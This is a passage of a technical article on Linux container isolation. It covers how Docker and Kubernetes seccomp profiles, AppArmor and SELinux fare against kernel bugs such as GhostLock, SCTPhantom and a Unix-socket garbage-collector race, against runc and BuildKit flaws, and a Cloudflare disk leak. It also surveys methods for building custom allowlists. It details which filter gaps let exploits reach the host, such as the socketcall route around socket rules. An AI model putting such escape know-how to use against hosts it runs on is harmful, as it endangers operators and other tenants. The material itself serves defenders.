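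An administrator who copied that policy would have replaced a list of several hundred permitted calls with a profile that blocked only one socket family. Pods could then have created user namespaces and used the keyring. Eight days after Copy Fail, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, whose ESP half needs that access to user namespaces. Another version of the policy in the same guide adds the short profile only to pods that have no seccomp setting, where it is better than no filter.

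The guide chooses a better error number than Docker does. The guide's rule returns the error a program would get from a kernel without AF_ALG, so a program that only checks for the feature can continue without it. Docker's rule returns EPERM, which some programs may treat as fatal, as the C library did with clone3.

### Is the runtime the fastest place to respond?

Docker's engineers argue that the container runtime is often the fastest place to mitigate a kernel bug, because one update protects every container on the host and needs no reboot. They write that for several days after Copy Fail was disclosed, the runtime was the only place where users could do anything about it without waiting for a new kernel.

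The timing mostly supports them. Moby had a rule against AF_ALG the day after the disclosure, whereas Red Hat released its patch for RHEL 8 on 6 May, according to REinject. Docker's account, published on 27 May, listed Ubuntu as still having no patched kernel. Xint says that it held the bug back for a month while distributions prepared, and that the major ones had updates out. Xint's account is hard to reconcile with these dates, at least for Ubuntu and RHEL 8.

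Docker's list of precautions also includes disabling the kernel module and applying a custom seccomp profile, neither of which requires a new version of Docker. On Ubuntu and Debian, where the module is separate from the kernel, an administrator could quickly disable it and protect every process on the host, including those outside containers. Updating Docker is easier for people who don't follow kernel security closely, probably most users, because they get the rule without having to know what AF_ALG is.

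The developers released the ban on socketcall about an hour after the first change and had to withdraw it five days later. A slower release might have revealed that current Go programs depended on the call. Even so, a broken game server is much less serious than an attacker with root on the host, and the users who lost their network connections could at least see that something was wrong.

A new filter also applies only to containers that start after the update. Restarting the Docker service, which Docker says is enough, works only if the containers restart too. Docker's live-restore option keeps them running, so administrators who use it have to restart the containers separately.

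### CVE-2025-39964 and the future of AF_ALG

The strongest argument for blocking AF_ALG is that it has had another serious bug besides Copy Fail. CVE-2025-39964 is a race condition in which two threads write to the same AF_ALG socket at once, leaving the kernel's record of the data inconsistent. Kernel developers fixed it in 2025 by allowing only one writer at a time. Researchers have since shown that an attacker can use the flaw to escape from a Docker container.

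The official descriptions made it sound much less dangerous. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-39964* says that a local user could crash the system or corrupt the results of encryption, but doesn't mention becoming root. One of the severity scores in Intruder's *CVE-2025-39964* (2025) is a moderate 5.5 out of 10, which reflects only the risk of a crash. On 18 September 2026, nearly a year after the bug's publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and gave federal agencies three days to act. Administrators who prioritized patches by that score could easily have left this one until later.

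Docker's rules from May also apply to this bug. An exploit has to open an AF_ALG socket before it can write to one, so it should fail at the first step under version 29.4.3 with AppArmor or SELinux. The default profile that most Docker users had when the bug became public would have let the exploit open the socket. Users who updated Docker because of Copy Fail also gained protection against this second bug, which a kernel patch for Copy Fail alone would not have provided.

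An attacker may also have used AF_ALG to break into a server in July. Bernd Zeimetz reported on a mailing list hosted by Openwall that someone had used a root exploit on a Debian web server. Almost the only trace was that the kernel had loaded the AF_ALG module, which nothing else on the machine was using. This is suggestive because few programs need the module, and *Copy Fail Mitigation* advises administrators to treat an unexplained appearance of the related encryption module as a sign of a possible attack. But nobody had established the cause. Debian had released a fix for Copy Fail by late May, so if the server was up to date, the attacker must have used another bug.

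Kernel developers now discourage any use of AF_ALG. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Proceeding To Deprecate AF_ALG Due To "Massive Attack Surface"* (Teo, 2026) relays a 1 June news report that Linux 7.2 would deprecate the interface and drop its support for encryption hardware. Deprecation doesn't remove the code, and many servers will run older kernels for years. On those servers, the runtime's profile and the host's LSM will still determine whether a container can reach AF_ALG.

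## GhostLock and SCTPhantom: bugs behind calls that stay allowed

Docker could block AF_ALG sockets because few programs open them, but it can't block futex, the system call behind thread locks, or Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Between July and September 2026, researchers published container escapes through futex, Unix sockets and SCTP, a network protocol that Docker's default profile also permits.

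### GhostLock, a flaw in thread locks

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a bug in the kernel's code for priority inheritance. When a thread finds a lock taken, it calls futex to sleep until another thread wakes it. If the sleeping thread is more urgent than the thread holding the lock, priority inheritance lets the kernel raise the holder's priority so that it finishes sooner.

Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) traces the bug to a cleanup function written on the assumption that a thread always cleans up after itself. One futex operation lets a thread move a sleeping thread from one futex to another. If the move would cause a deadlock, the kernel undoes it but clears the wrong thread's record. The sleeping thread keeps a pointer to memory that the kernel soon reuses. The mistake entered Linux in version 2.6.39, in 2011, and kernel developers fixed it in 7.1. An attacker needs no capability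 or user namespace, only a kernel built with priority inheritance for futexes. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) notes that all standard kernel builds contain the affected code.

Nebula Security describes its exploit as 97% stable. The exploit gives an ordinary user root access in about five seconds, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*. Google paid Nebula $92,337 for it through kernelCTF.

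Nebula also calls the exploit a container escape. Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* reports that the AlmaLinux distribution's advisory agrees, and that the attacker needs no special capabilities inside the container. Those statements don't specify a seccomp profile. The Google award doesn't show that the exploit works under Docker's default profile either, because kernelCTF entrants attack Google's own test machines, not a Docker container. The evidence that it does is that Docker's profile allows all the calls the exploit uses. The Japanese technology site @IT's *Linuxカーネルに15年潜伏した脆弱性が見つかる 攻撃成功率は97%* (2026) describes these as futex, a scheduling call, prctl (which changes a process's own settings) and ordinary network traffic.

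Nebula reported the bug on 18 April, and kernel developers merged a fix two days later. They added it to older kernel branches on 4 May, about two months before Nebula published its write-up. When Linuxiac surveyed distributions, Amazon Linux was still waiting for a fix and several older Ubuntu releases remained vulnerable.

Solar Designer wrote on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall that there was no good mitigation, because futex is core functionality. Nebula replied that the kernel option RANDOMIZE_KSTACK_OFFSET would keep even the best possible success rate below 2%. The option shifts the kernel's working memory by a random amount at each system call, so an attacker can't easily predict where the reused memory will be. Given the 97% figure, Nebula presumably tested with the option off. Nebula considers 2% low enough for a personal computer or a server, but that may be optimistic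 for a server that runs strangers' containers, where an attacker may get many attempts.

### SCTPhantom and a test under the default profile

The evidence against the default profile is more direct for SCTPhantom, CVE-2026-64564. SCTP, a protocol used heavily in phone networks, carries messages between two machines over several network paths at once. It lets one machine tell the other to add or drop a path. Tencent's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes a sequence of these requests that makes the Linux kernel delete its record of a path but keep using that record. The vulnerability dates from a change written in December 2007 and released in Linux 2.6.25.

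Tencent's researchers found the bug in July 2026 with Corvus AI, a system of AI agents that reads kernel code, builds test kernels and runs experiments on them. They exploited the bug to become root on Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04, Rocky Linux 9 and a system from the OpenCloudOS family. They then ran a version of the exploit in a container under the default seccomp profile, without CAP_NET_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Six of eight attempts reached root on the host, and the other two failed without crashing it.

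Eight attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but even one escape would have shown that the filter did not stop the exploit. The test also showed that the attack did not need CAP_NET_ADMIN, contrary to Tencent's earlier impression. The first versions of the exploit changed two network settings that only an administrator can change. Corvus AI later found that a program can turn on the same features for a single socket without that privilege.

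Fourie Zhang, who reported the bug, explained on the Openwall list that an attacker needs the CAP_NET_RAW capability to build the malicious packet, and that Docker grants it by default. Operators can remove the capability, which would affect few applications. Kubernetes' Restricted policy already requires pods to drop it.

Dropping CAP_NET_RAW should work only with a filter. In an unconfined pod, an attacker could create a user namespace and a network namespace together and have CAP_NET_RAW there, and Zhang says the exploit works with or without a separate network namespace. The default profile did nothing against SCTPhantom in Tencent's test, but it blocks the calls that create these namespaces, so it would probably stop the known exploit in a container that also lacked the capability. Tencent doesn't report testing that combination.

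Many machines don't have SCTP available. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and its relatives, the module is in an optional package whose settings prevent ordinary users from loading it, as Solar Designer pointed out on the same list. An administrator would have to install the package and load the module before anyone could attack it. Elsewhere, administrators can unload and block the SCTP module, though they can't unload futex, and Zhang confirmed in the thread *CVE-2026-64564* (2026) that removing and blocking SCTP should prevent exploitation.

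### A bug in Unix sockets

On 22 September the security company DepthFirst published a container escape through AF_UNIX, the address family for Unix sockets. Programs can use these sockets to pass open files, including other sockets. If two sockets are each waiting inside the other, no program can reach them, but the kernel still counts them as in use. A garbage collector in the kernel finds and frees such groups.

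The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) explains that the bug, CVE-2026-80521, is a race in this collector. If the collector runs at the wrong moment, it frees part of a group but leaves a pointer to that part in a list. On its next run, it follows the pointer into freed memory.

The vulnerable code dates from Linux 6.10, though developers also copied it into the older 6.1 and 6.6 branches. *Unix GC Remastered* (Acherir, 2026) describes how kernel developers rewrote the collector from scratch and analyzes another recent use-after-free bug in the new version, CVE-2025-40214. Acherir still considers the code prone to bugs.

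DepthFirst's exploit uses only system calls that seccomp allows, since the default profiles of Docker and Kubernetes' runtimes permit Unix sockets. Programs in containers use these sockets to connect to local databases, logging services and much else. It is less accurate to say, as The Hacker News does, that the exploit bypasses seccomp filtering. Kernel developers fixed the bug on 6 August, but almost seven weeks later Ubuntu had not released the fix for any of its three affected long-term versions. By then DepthFirst had published exploit code for the newest of them, and neither DepthFirst nor Ubuntu had offered a workaround.

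### Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe

An older bug, Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), was also reachable through indispensable calls. It had been in Linux since 2007 and was publicly disclosed in October 2016. An attacker could exploit it with mmap, which maps a file into memory, madvise, which tells the kernel how a program will use its memory, and an ordinary write to the special file that gives a process access to its own memory. Docker blocked ptrace at the time, which closed another way to make that write. But a filter can't block writes by file path, and every program that loads a shared library uses mmap.

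Dirty COW depended on a single madvise option, the one for discarding memory, which a seccomp filter could have checked because it is an integer. However, memory allocators use the same option to return unused memory to the system, so blocking it could have made ordinary programs keep far more memory than they needed.

Max Kellermann disclosed Dirty Pipe, CVE-2022-0847, in March 2022. From Linux 5.8 onward, the kernel could fail to reset a flag on a pipe, the channel that carries one program's output to another. Data written to the pipe could then end up in the page cache of a file that the attacker could only read. Exploiting the bug requires a pipe, the splice call and an ordinary write, but no capability or user namespace. Like Copy Fail, it could affect other containers that shared the file.

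Denying the pipe call to stop Dirty Pipe would break almost any container. A shell creates a pipe for every command that feeds another, and Python and other languages use pipes to read the output of programs they start. The filter would also have to deny pipe2, a newer version of the call. Even with both blocked, a program could create a named pipe, which is a file that works the same way.

Denying splice would have been more realistic, because fewer programs need it. But since Linux 5.12 the kernel has treated sendfile, which web servers use to send files, as a splice when the destination is a pipe. A filter can't block only those calls, because it receives the destination as a number that could stand for any open file. An administrator would have had to block sendfile as well, or install the patched kernel.

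### What an argument filter could still refuse

A filter can allow a system call without allowing everything the call can do. The filter in Google's Chrome browser, for example, allowed slightly too much. Chrome runs code from web pages in renderer processes, under a seccomp filter much stricter than Docker's. Renderers exchange messages with the rest of the browser over Unix sockets, so the filter has to allow the calls that send and receive them.

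Those calls take a flags argument. One flag, MSG_OOB, marks a byte as urgent so that the receiver can read it before the rest. Chrome didn't use the flag, but its filter allowed it. Penligent's *CVE-2025-38236* explains that a certain sequence of urgent messages on a Unix socket left the kernel with a pointer to freed memory. Google's Project Zero security team showed that an attacker who could already run code in a renderer could use the bug to write anywhere in kernel memory on Debian Trixie. In response, Chrome's developers changed the filter to stop renderers from sending messages with the flag.

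The change is simple because the flag is a single bit, with the value 1, in an argument that the filter can read. A similar rule in Docker's profile would have the added drawback of blocking urgent data on TCP connections, because the filter can read the open socket's number but not its type. Old protocols such as Telnet and FTP use urgent data, but most containers would be unaffected.

The bugs from 2026 differ in how well they suit this treatment:

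| Bug | What a rule could test | Values to refuse | What would stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-38236 | Flags of the sending and receiving calls | Any that include 1 | Urgent data on TCP |
| GhostLock | Operation, the second argument of futex | 11 and 12 | Some real-time programs |
| SCTPhantom | Protocol, the third argument of socket | 132 | Programs that use SCTP |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Nothing that singles it out | None | Not applicable |

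GhostLock requires two futex operations, FUTEX_WAIT_REQUEUE_PI (number 11) and FUTEX_CMP_REQUEUE_PI (number 12). The first puts a thread to sleep in a way that lets another thread move it, and the second moves it. According to Nebula, the faulty cleanup happens only during such a move, so a filter that refused these operations should prevent the bug from being triggered. Ordinary locks use other operations and would keep working.

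*futex read once* shows that programs use the two operations when threads that share a lock with priority inheritance wait for an event, such as new data arriving. Software with strict timing requirements, such as audio or machine control, might need this, but a typical web server or build job wouldn't. The page is about another bug in the code for these operations, so a rule against them would also be useful against that bug.

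Red Hat says that environments without real-time scheduling or priority-inheritance futexes have "reduced exposure" to GhostLock. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker running code in a container can make priority-inheritance futex calls even if no legitimate program there does. The main benefit of having no such programs is that an operator can block those calls without breaking anything.

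Programs normally add a flag, 128, to the operation number when a futex belongs to a single process. Operation 12 therefore usually reaches the filter as 140, and a rule that compared the whole argument with 12 would miss it. The filter must mask out this flag and one other before comparing. It must also cover futex_time64, a version of the call for 32-bit programs.

A rule that blocks the only known route to the faulty cleanup would be more useful than one aimed at the published exploit. According to @IT, Nebula's exploit relies on a rarely used option of prctl to fill the reused memory with data the attacker chooses. A filter could refuse that option too, but another attacker might fill the memory some other way.

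A seccomp rule against SCTPhantom would refuse socket calls that request protocol 132, the number for SCTP. This would affect few containers outside phone networks. But a program can also set the protocol to 0, which selects the kernel's default. For one type of internet socket, that default is SCTP if the SCTP module is loaded, so the rule would also have to refuse that socket type with protocol 0.

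Even then, a program could get around it by opening the socket through socketcall, the same gap Docker ran into with AF_ALG. SELinux doesn't have that gap, and it can distinguish an SCTP socket from a TCP one. For most administrators, blocking the SCTP module is easier than either.

Filtering system call arguments doesn't help with DepthFirst's bug, because the request to pass an open file over a Unix socket is in a message in memory, which the filter can't read. Refusing every call that can send such a message would also break programs that use the same calls for ordinary network traffic.

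In May 2026, during a discussion of Dirty Frag on the Openwall list, Greg Dahlman proposed that each Linux system have a file listing the address families programs may use. Dahlman thought most people need only the five that Docker's short-lived 2017 rule allowed. A list of those five would have stopped Copy Fail. But it would have left both later socket bugs reachable, because it permits IPv4 and IPv6, which carry SCTP, and Unix sockets, which the garbage collector handles.

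### DepthFirst's argument that containers are no longer a boundary

DepthFirst concluded from its bug that containers are no longer a security boundary. It argues that the shared kernel has always been the weak point of containers, and that AI has recently made kernel bugs much easier to find and can turn a newly disclosed bug into a working exploit in a single attempt. Because distributions take weeks to ship fixes, it says, an attacker with few resources can wait for a disclosure and attack machines that have no patch yet. DepthFirst advises moving untrusted workloads to microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel, such as those that Firecracker or Kata Containers create.

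DepthFirst's own bug is good evidence for most of this. The company found it with an AI model trained to look for vulnerabilities. When it reported the bug to the kernel's security team on 5 August, it learned that a researcher at OpenAI had independently reported it. If two groups found the bug within a short time, an attacker might have too. Ubuntu's delay then left users exposed after the exploit was public.

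DepthFirst's figures are less convincing. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes DepthFirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Kernel developers give a vulnerability number to almost any fix that could conceivably affect security, so the count is a poor measure of how many bugs an attacker in a container could use. Solar Designer similarly argued in the discussion of GhostLock that what matters in practice is proof, or at least an expectation, that someone can exploit a bug. The Cybernews article leads with CVE-2026-72018, a flaw that an attacker can use only with CAP_NET_ADMIN over the whole system, which a default container doesn't have.

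DepthFirst, Nebula Security and other companies behind this year's disclosures sell AI-based security, and alarming findings help them attract customers. This is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. Google, which sells container hosting, gives much the same advice about untrusted code.

Other defenses may keep an attacker inside a container even when the kernel is vulnerable. In Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, Rickerd recalls using Copy Fail to become root inside an OpenShift pod almost immediately, then failing to reach the host despite its vulnerable kernel. Rickerd credits OpenShift's other layers, but the result shows only that one person didn't find a way out, and Im escaped with the same bug on Amazon's EKS. GhostLock and SCTPhantom are harder for other layers to contain because their exploits take control of the kernel itself, whereas Copy Fail alters cached files.

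A stronger reply is that virtual machines, the alternative, have the same weakness. They usually run on a Linux host too, and AI makes bugs in that host easier to find. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could break out of its sandbox, which runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes finding the starting point of an escape within three days. The bug, CVE-2026-99999, was in the host's ordinary networking code, which handles packets from the guest, and not in Firecracker or KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

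iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that a follow-up exploit ran code as root on the host. For that demonstration, Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root, without the jailer, a companion program that production systems use to restrict it. The jailer removes Firecracker's privileges and confines it with namespaces and seccomp filters. Amazon said that its own services were not affected.

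PwnEscape shows that a microVM isn't a guarantee, but the comparison still favors microVMs for untrusted code. Vercel rated one finding from its challenge critical. According to Cybernews, the engineer Ed Woodruff notes that Hyunwoo Kim alone has found four vulnerabilities in KVM, but argues that the kernel as a whole has orders of magnitude more. Bounties also support the case for microVMs, although sponsors set them for many reasons. Google paid $92,337 for GhostLock and, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, $250,000 for one of Kim's escapes from a virtual machine. Vercel paid Yibelo $50,000, the most its rules allowed, and security experts complained that this was far too little.

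## runc and BuildKit: escapes the filter does not see, and flaws that switch it off

A seccomp filter may stop a kernel exploit by refusing a system call the exploit needs, but it often can't stop exploits of bugs in runc, the program that sets up containers. runc does much of its work before the container's filter is in place, so the filter can't block the harm if a hostile image misdirects runc at that stage. Sometimes the attacker's own process carries out part of the attack, but it needs only the calls that open, read and write files, which the filter has to allow because every container uses them.

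### CVE-2019-5736 and runc's own file

To start a program in a container, runc launches a second copy of itself, runc init. *Breaking out of Docker via runC* (Avrahami, 2019) describes how this process enters the container, applies the restrictions to itself and then calls execve to replace itself with the program the user requested. Before that call, a program from the host runs briefly inside the container.

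This arrangement had already caused one flaw, CVE-2016-9962. runc init held files from the host open, and a process in the container could use them to reach the host's filesystem. As part of the fix, runc's developers set a flag that stops other processes from inspecting runc init, but the kernel clears that flag at execve.

In February 2019 runc's maintainers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, which Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski had found. A container could trick runc into running itself again in place of the requested program. The new runc process no longer had the flag that blocked access to runc's file on the host through /proc, the directory where the kernel publishes information about processes. A root process in the container could then reach the file and overwrite it, and the next time Docker used runc, the attacker's code ran as root on the host.

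Inside the container, the attack needs execve, openat and write. Docker's default profile has to allow all three, and its filter cannot read the path passed to openat. The attacker's code then runs on the host, where the container's filter doesn't apply.

Docker's default seccomp profile seems not to have stopped this bug, though it sometimes gets credit for doing so. Avrahami writes that the bug affected Docker containers with default settings, which include the profile. The original advisory, *CVE-2019-5736* (Sarai, 2019), lists which defenses worked and does not mention seccomp, though that omission would be weak evidence by itself. The default AppArmor policy did not stop the attack. SELinux protected Podman and one of Fedora's Docker packages, but not the other, moby-engine, which apparently ran containers under the runtime's own label.

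User namespaces did stop it, as long as the container's namespace did not include the host's root user. The operator starts the whole container in a user namespace, so the container's root is an ordinary user on the host and cannot overwrite a file owned by the host's root. Seccomp can still stop processes inside the container from creating further user namespaces.

runc's developers fixed the bug by having runc make a temporary copy of itself in memory, seal the copy against changes and run that in the container. An attacker who reaches the copy can't alter the file on disk. According to Avrahami, the copy counted toward the container's memory limit, so the kernel could kill processes in containers with limits of around 10 MB.

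### CVE-2024-21626 and a leaked file descriptor

When a program opens a file or directory, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that identifies the open file or directory. From version 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11, runc accidentally left a descriptor for a host directory open while setting up a container. The directory held control group settings, but a process that starts in any host directory can reach the rest of the host's files.

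*Leaky Vessels deep dive* (McNamara, 2024) explains how the security company Snyk found the flaw. McNamara recorded the system calls that Docker made while building a tiny image, then searched about 21,000 lines of output for the name of the image's working directory. One line showed a call to chdir, which changes a process's working directory. The runtime had made this call itself, with a path that the image's author controlled. If that path led through the leaked descriptor, the container's program started in a directory on the host.

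A filter could not reasonably block chdir, because shells use it for every "cd" command, and a filter can't distinguish a safe path from a dangerous one. Once the program has started in the wrong directory, it needs only ordinary file calls. OSV's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024) describes four variants. Two require someone to run a malicious image, and two work from inside an existing container when an administrator runs a command there. One variant in each pair also uses execve to reach and overwrite a program on the host.

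Sarai (2024) says in *runc* that user namespaces and LSMs such as SELinux reduce the damage but don't prevent the escape. Sarai knew of no general workaround except to run only trusted images and never use "runc exec", the command that starts a new process in an existing container. According to OSV, allowing only the root directory as a working directory stops two of the four variants, because an attacker cannot redirect that path.

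The fix came in runc 1.1.12, which checks after chdir that the working directory is inside the container and closes runc's internal descriptors just before execve. Both measures should still work if a later version leaks another descriptor. runc's developers also examined the runtimes crun, youki and LXC. None appeared to leak a descriptor that an attacker could use, which the developers attributed to "pure luck" in youki's case, but none checked the directory after chdir either.

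### Three runc flaws in November 2025

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws on 5 November. Some files in /proc control settings for the whole host, and a write to the wrong one can crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. runc normally prevents containers from writing to these files. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an attacker could redirect runc during setup by replacing a file it was about to use with a link to another.

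| Flaw | What runc was trying to do | What it could do instead | Main call runc makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Hide a sensitive /proc file by mounting an empty device over it | Mount a sensitive file so that the container can write to it | mount |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Mount the container's console | The same | mount |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Write a security label to a file in /proc | Write to a different file in /proc | write |

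Docker's profile blocks the mount system call in an ordinary container, but it can't stop a misdirected mount by runc, which has to finish its own mounts before it installs the filter. Otherwise the filter would block them too. After a misdirected mount, the container only needs to open a file and write to it, which the filter allows.

CVE-2025-52881 can also weaken AppArmor and SELinux confinement. runc writes a label that sets which policy applies to the new process, and if it writes the label to the wrong place, the process may start without that policy. OSV's *runc container escape and denial of service due to arbitrary write gadgets* (2025) compares the flaw to CVE-2019-19921, an earlier bug in the same step.

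An attacker may not need permission to run containers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker could exploit the flaw through Docker's build command with a standard Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image). A service that built images for strangers was therefore exposed even if it never ran the finished images.

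CNCF recommends user namespaces that do not map the host's root user, and running the container's program as an ordinary user. It says AppArmor and SELinux help only partially, and it does not list seccomp. The fixes are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Docker has included runc 1.5.2 in its static binaries since 30 September 2026, but runc can also come from a separate package, so "runc --version" is a more reliable check than Docker's version number.

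### Leftover data on Cloudflare's disks

The microVMs that several security companies recommend for untrusted code also depend on host software that a system call filter doesn't control. Cloudflare Containers runs each container in its own Firecracker microVM (Antipov, 2026, *Cloudflare отдавала контейнерам чужие данные с диска. Причиной стала одна настройка*). The same system runs Cloudflare Sandboxes, a product for untrusted code, including code written by AI agents. On 24 September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw that could expose data earlier workloads had left on disk.

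The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) traces the flaw to one storage setting. Cloudflare's servers handed out disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks from a pool that many customers shared. Linux normally wipes a block before giving it to a new owner, but Cloudflare had turned this off. If a new container wrote 4 kilobytes to a reused block, it could read any data a previous customer had left in the other 60.

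Researchers at the security company Accomplish reported the flaw on 4 September. They found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts and on 20 of 22 machines, including databases, browser profiles and files of credentials. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, and the researchers did not show a way to change another customer's live data. They count the flaw as their sixth escape from a code sandbox since July, but it is not a container escape in the usual sense because it gave no control over the host or another container.

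No seccomp rule would have been useful here, because the container was reading and writing its own disk, and the arguments to those calls don't show whether a block holds old data. The microVM's separate kernel didn't help either, because the host supplied the disk. Antipov reports that Cloudflare turned wiping back on by 7 September. Old data remained on the disks of running containers and in cached image layers, and the company didn't finish clearing it until 19 September. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone else had used the method, but it could check only the records it had kept, and it has not said when it first turned wiping off.

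### An empty name and an invalid value

Operators sometimes switch off the seccomp filter because it breaks a program. Two flaws, one in Kubernetes and one in Docker's build system, could also remove it without the operator's agreement.

The Kubernetes flaw, CVE-2023-2431, was in the kubelet, which ran a pod unconfined if its Localhost profile had an empty file name. Balaji, announcing the flaw for the Kubernetes Security Response Committee, gave its severity as low, 3.4 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker who already has high privileges. On most clusters, that attacker could have run an unconfined pod anyway by omitting the seccomp setting.

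The flaw was more useful to an attacker on clusters with the Restricted policy, where leaving the setting out does not work. A Localhost profile with an empty name could probably have passed, because the policy checks only the type of profile. Someone could also have left the name empty by accident, for instance by using a template that took it from a blank variable. The committee's remedy was to upgrade the kubelet, but any affected container that was already running would still have needed a restart.

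CVE-2026-61711 was a flaw in BuildKit, which Docker uses to build images. BuildKit runs the commands in a Dockerfile inside containers. A component called a frontend turns the Dockerfile into a detailed build request, which includes a security mode for the build container. Users can substitute a frontend that someone else has written. BuildKit is supposed to run a container without the usual sandbox only if the user has granted the security.insecure permission.

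According to OSV's *CVE-2026-61711 affecting package moby-engine 25.0.3-19* (2026), a custom frontend could send BuildKit a mode that didn't exist. BuildKit treated the unknown value as a request for no sandbox without checking for the required permission, so the build container ran without seccomp or AppArmor.

Docker notes that limits on capabilities still applied, but a process without a filter may be able to create a user namespace and gain capabilities there. On an unpatched host that allowed such namespaces, it could then have reached the nf_tables bug CVE-2026-23111 and Fragnesia. The keyring calls, io_uring and, on an AppArmor host, AF_ALG sockets would have been available too. CVE-2026-61711 could therefore have made many older exploits work again, although it was not an escape by itself.

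Docker fixed the flaw on 26 June 2026 in version 29.6.1, which includes BuildKit 0.31.1. Other distributors of the software may take longer. OSV's record for Microsoft's Azure Linux, last updated on 30 August, listed every version of the package up to 25.0.3-19 as affected. It listed no fixed version.

In both flaws, the software treated a value it couldn't use as a request for no filter. It would have been safer to return an error and not start the container.

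### Checking that a process has a filter

A pod's manifest or a Docker command shows only what someone requested. To find out whether a process actually has a filter, an operator can read its status file in /proc, which the kernel generates afresh each time. For a Docker container named "web", these commands find the main process and print the relevant lines:

```
$ pid=$(docker inspect --format '{{.State.Pid}}' web)
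$ grep Seccomp /proc/$pid/status
Seccomp:	2
Seccomp_filters:	1
```

The number on the Seccomp line has three possible values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The process is unconfined |
| 1 | The process is in strict mode, the original version with four permitted calls |
| 2 | The process has at least one filter |

The second line, which older kernels omit, gives the number of filters. On a Kubernetes node, crictl inspect prints the process ID to look up. Someone without node access can use kubectl exec to run "grep Seccomp /proc/1/status" inside the container. Process 1 is normally the container's main process, but in a pod whose containers share a process list, it may belong to Kubernetes' own helper container. Checking from the host is also safer if the image is untrusted, because a hostile image can include a fake grep.

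The container's main process is the one to check, because some programs install filters of their own. Chrome, for example, filters the processes that handle web pages. In an unconfined container running Chrome, those processes would show 2 while the main process showed 0.

A value of 2 doesn't show what the filter blocks, because Docker's default profile gives the same value as one that only logs calls or one that refuses only AF_ALG sockets. Running "unshare --user true" inside the container is a quick further test. If it succeeds, the container can create user namespaces, and either the filter is weaker than Docker's default or the operator has granted CAP_SYS_ADMIN. If it fails, the filter may be responsible, but so may AppArmor or a host setting. To know for certain what the filter blocks, the operator has to read the rules the runtime received.

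Build containers are harder to check because they exist only briefly. A Dockerfile can include a step that prints the Seccomp line from the status file. This would reveal an accidental loss of the filter, but it would not reliably expose a malicious frontend, which could presumably request normal protection for that step and an invalid mode for the next. The BuildKit version number is therefore a better indication than the status file of whether builds are protected against CVE-2026-61711.

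## Custom allowlists for code-execution sandboxes and their measured effect

Docker's default profile has to suit almost any image, so it allows far more system calls than a single program uses. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, Lo and colleagues, 2017) found that eight popular images, including Nginx, MySQL and Redis, used less than 34% of the system calls that the default profile then allowed. A custom allowlist written for one workload can block the rest. For example, Docker can't block Unix sockets for everyone, but an operator can block them for a program known never to open them.

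The hard part of writing a custom allowlist is finding out which system calls a program needs. An operator can record the calls it makes, analyze its code, or let it start up and then remove the calls it no longer needs from the allowlist.

### Recording a workload's calls

Wan and colleagues recorded each container's system calls with the monitoring tool sysdig while running automated tests. They sent the web servers a rising number of requests and ran standard benchmarks on the databases. New calls stopped appearing within two minutes. A script then turned each container's recorded calls into a Docker profile that allowed only those calls. The profiles allowed between 66 calls, for Node.js, and 105, for MySQL.

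Recording misses any call that the tests don't trigger. A database might make some calls only when it recovers from a crash, and the filter would then block them. Wan and colleagues ran 30 typical tasks under the new profiles, and none of them made a blocked call. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tasks were simple ones, such as creating a table or fetching a page, and were much like the tests used to create the profiles. If the image contains malicious code that runs during the tests, that code's calls are also added to the allowlist.

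A recorded profile includes calls that the program itself never makes. Docker's hello-world image only prints a message and exits, yet Wan and colleagues recorded 24 calls for it. Of these, 22 came from the runtime's start-up steps, and the program added only write and exit.

### Analyzing the code

Canella and colleagues built Chestnut, a static analysis tool that examines a program without running it. It works either on source code during compilation or on the finished program. In a finished program, it finds each instruction that enters the kernel and traces backward to determine which system call number the program put in the register. It then works out which functions lead to that instruction. This step is needed because nearly every program links to the C library, which contains code for almost every system call, so listing every call in the library would allow almost everything.

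This method tends to produce lists that are too long. Programs often use pointers to choose which function to run at runtime, so the analysis has to assume many possible choices. Chestnut's compiler version allowed 105 system calls for Nginx, of which the tests used 48. For the PDF tool mutool, it allowed 61, of which the tests used 16. The real excess is probably somewhat smaller, because tests miss some calls that programs need.

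Static analysis can also leave out calls that a program needs. It can't follow plug-ins loaded later, machine code the program generates, or other programs it starts. The git commands diff and log start other programs, which inherit the filter. Both commands failed until the researchers recorded the missing calls and added them. But a Chestnut-filtered copy of Nginx handled about 100,000 requests for a real website over six months without making a call that the filter refused.

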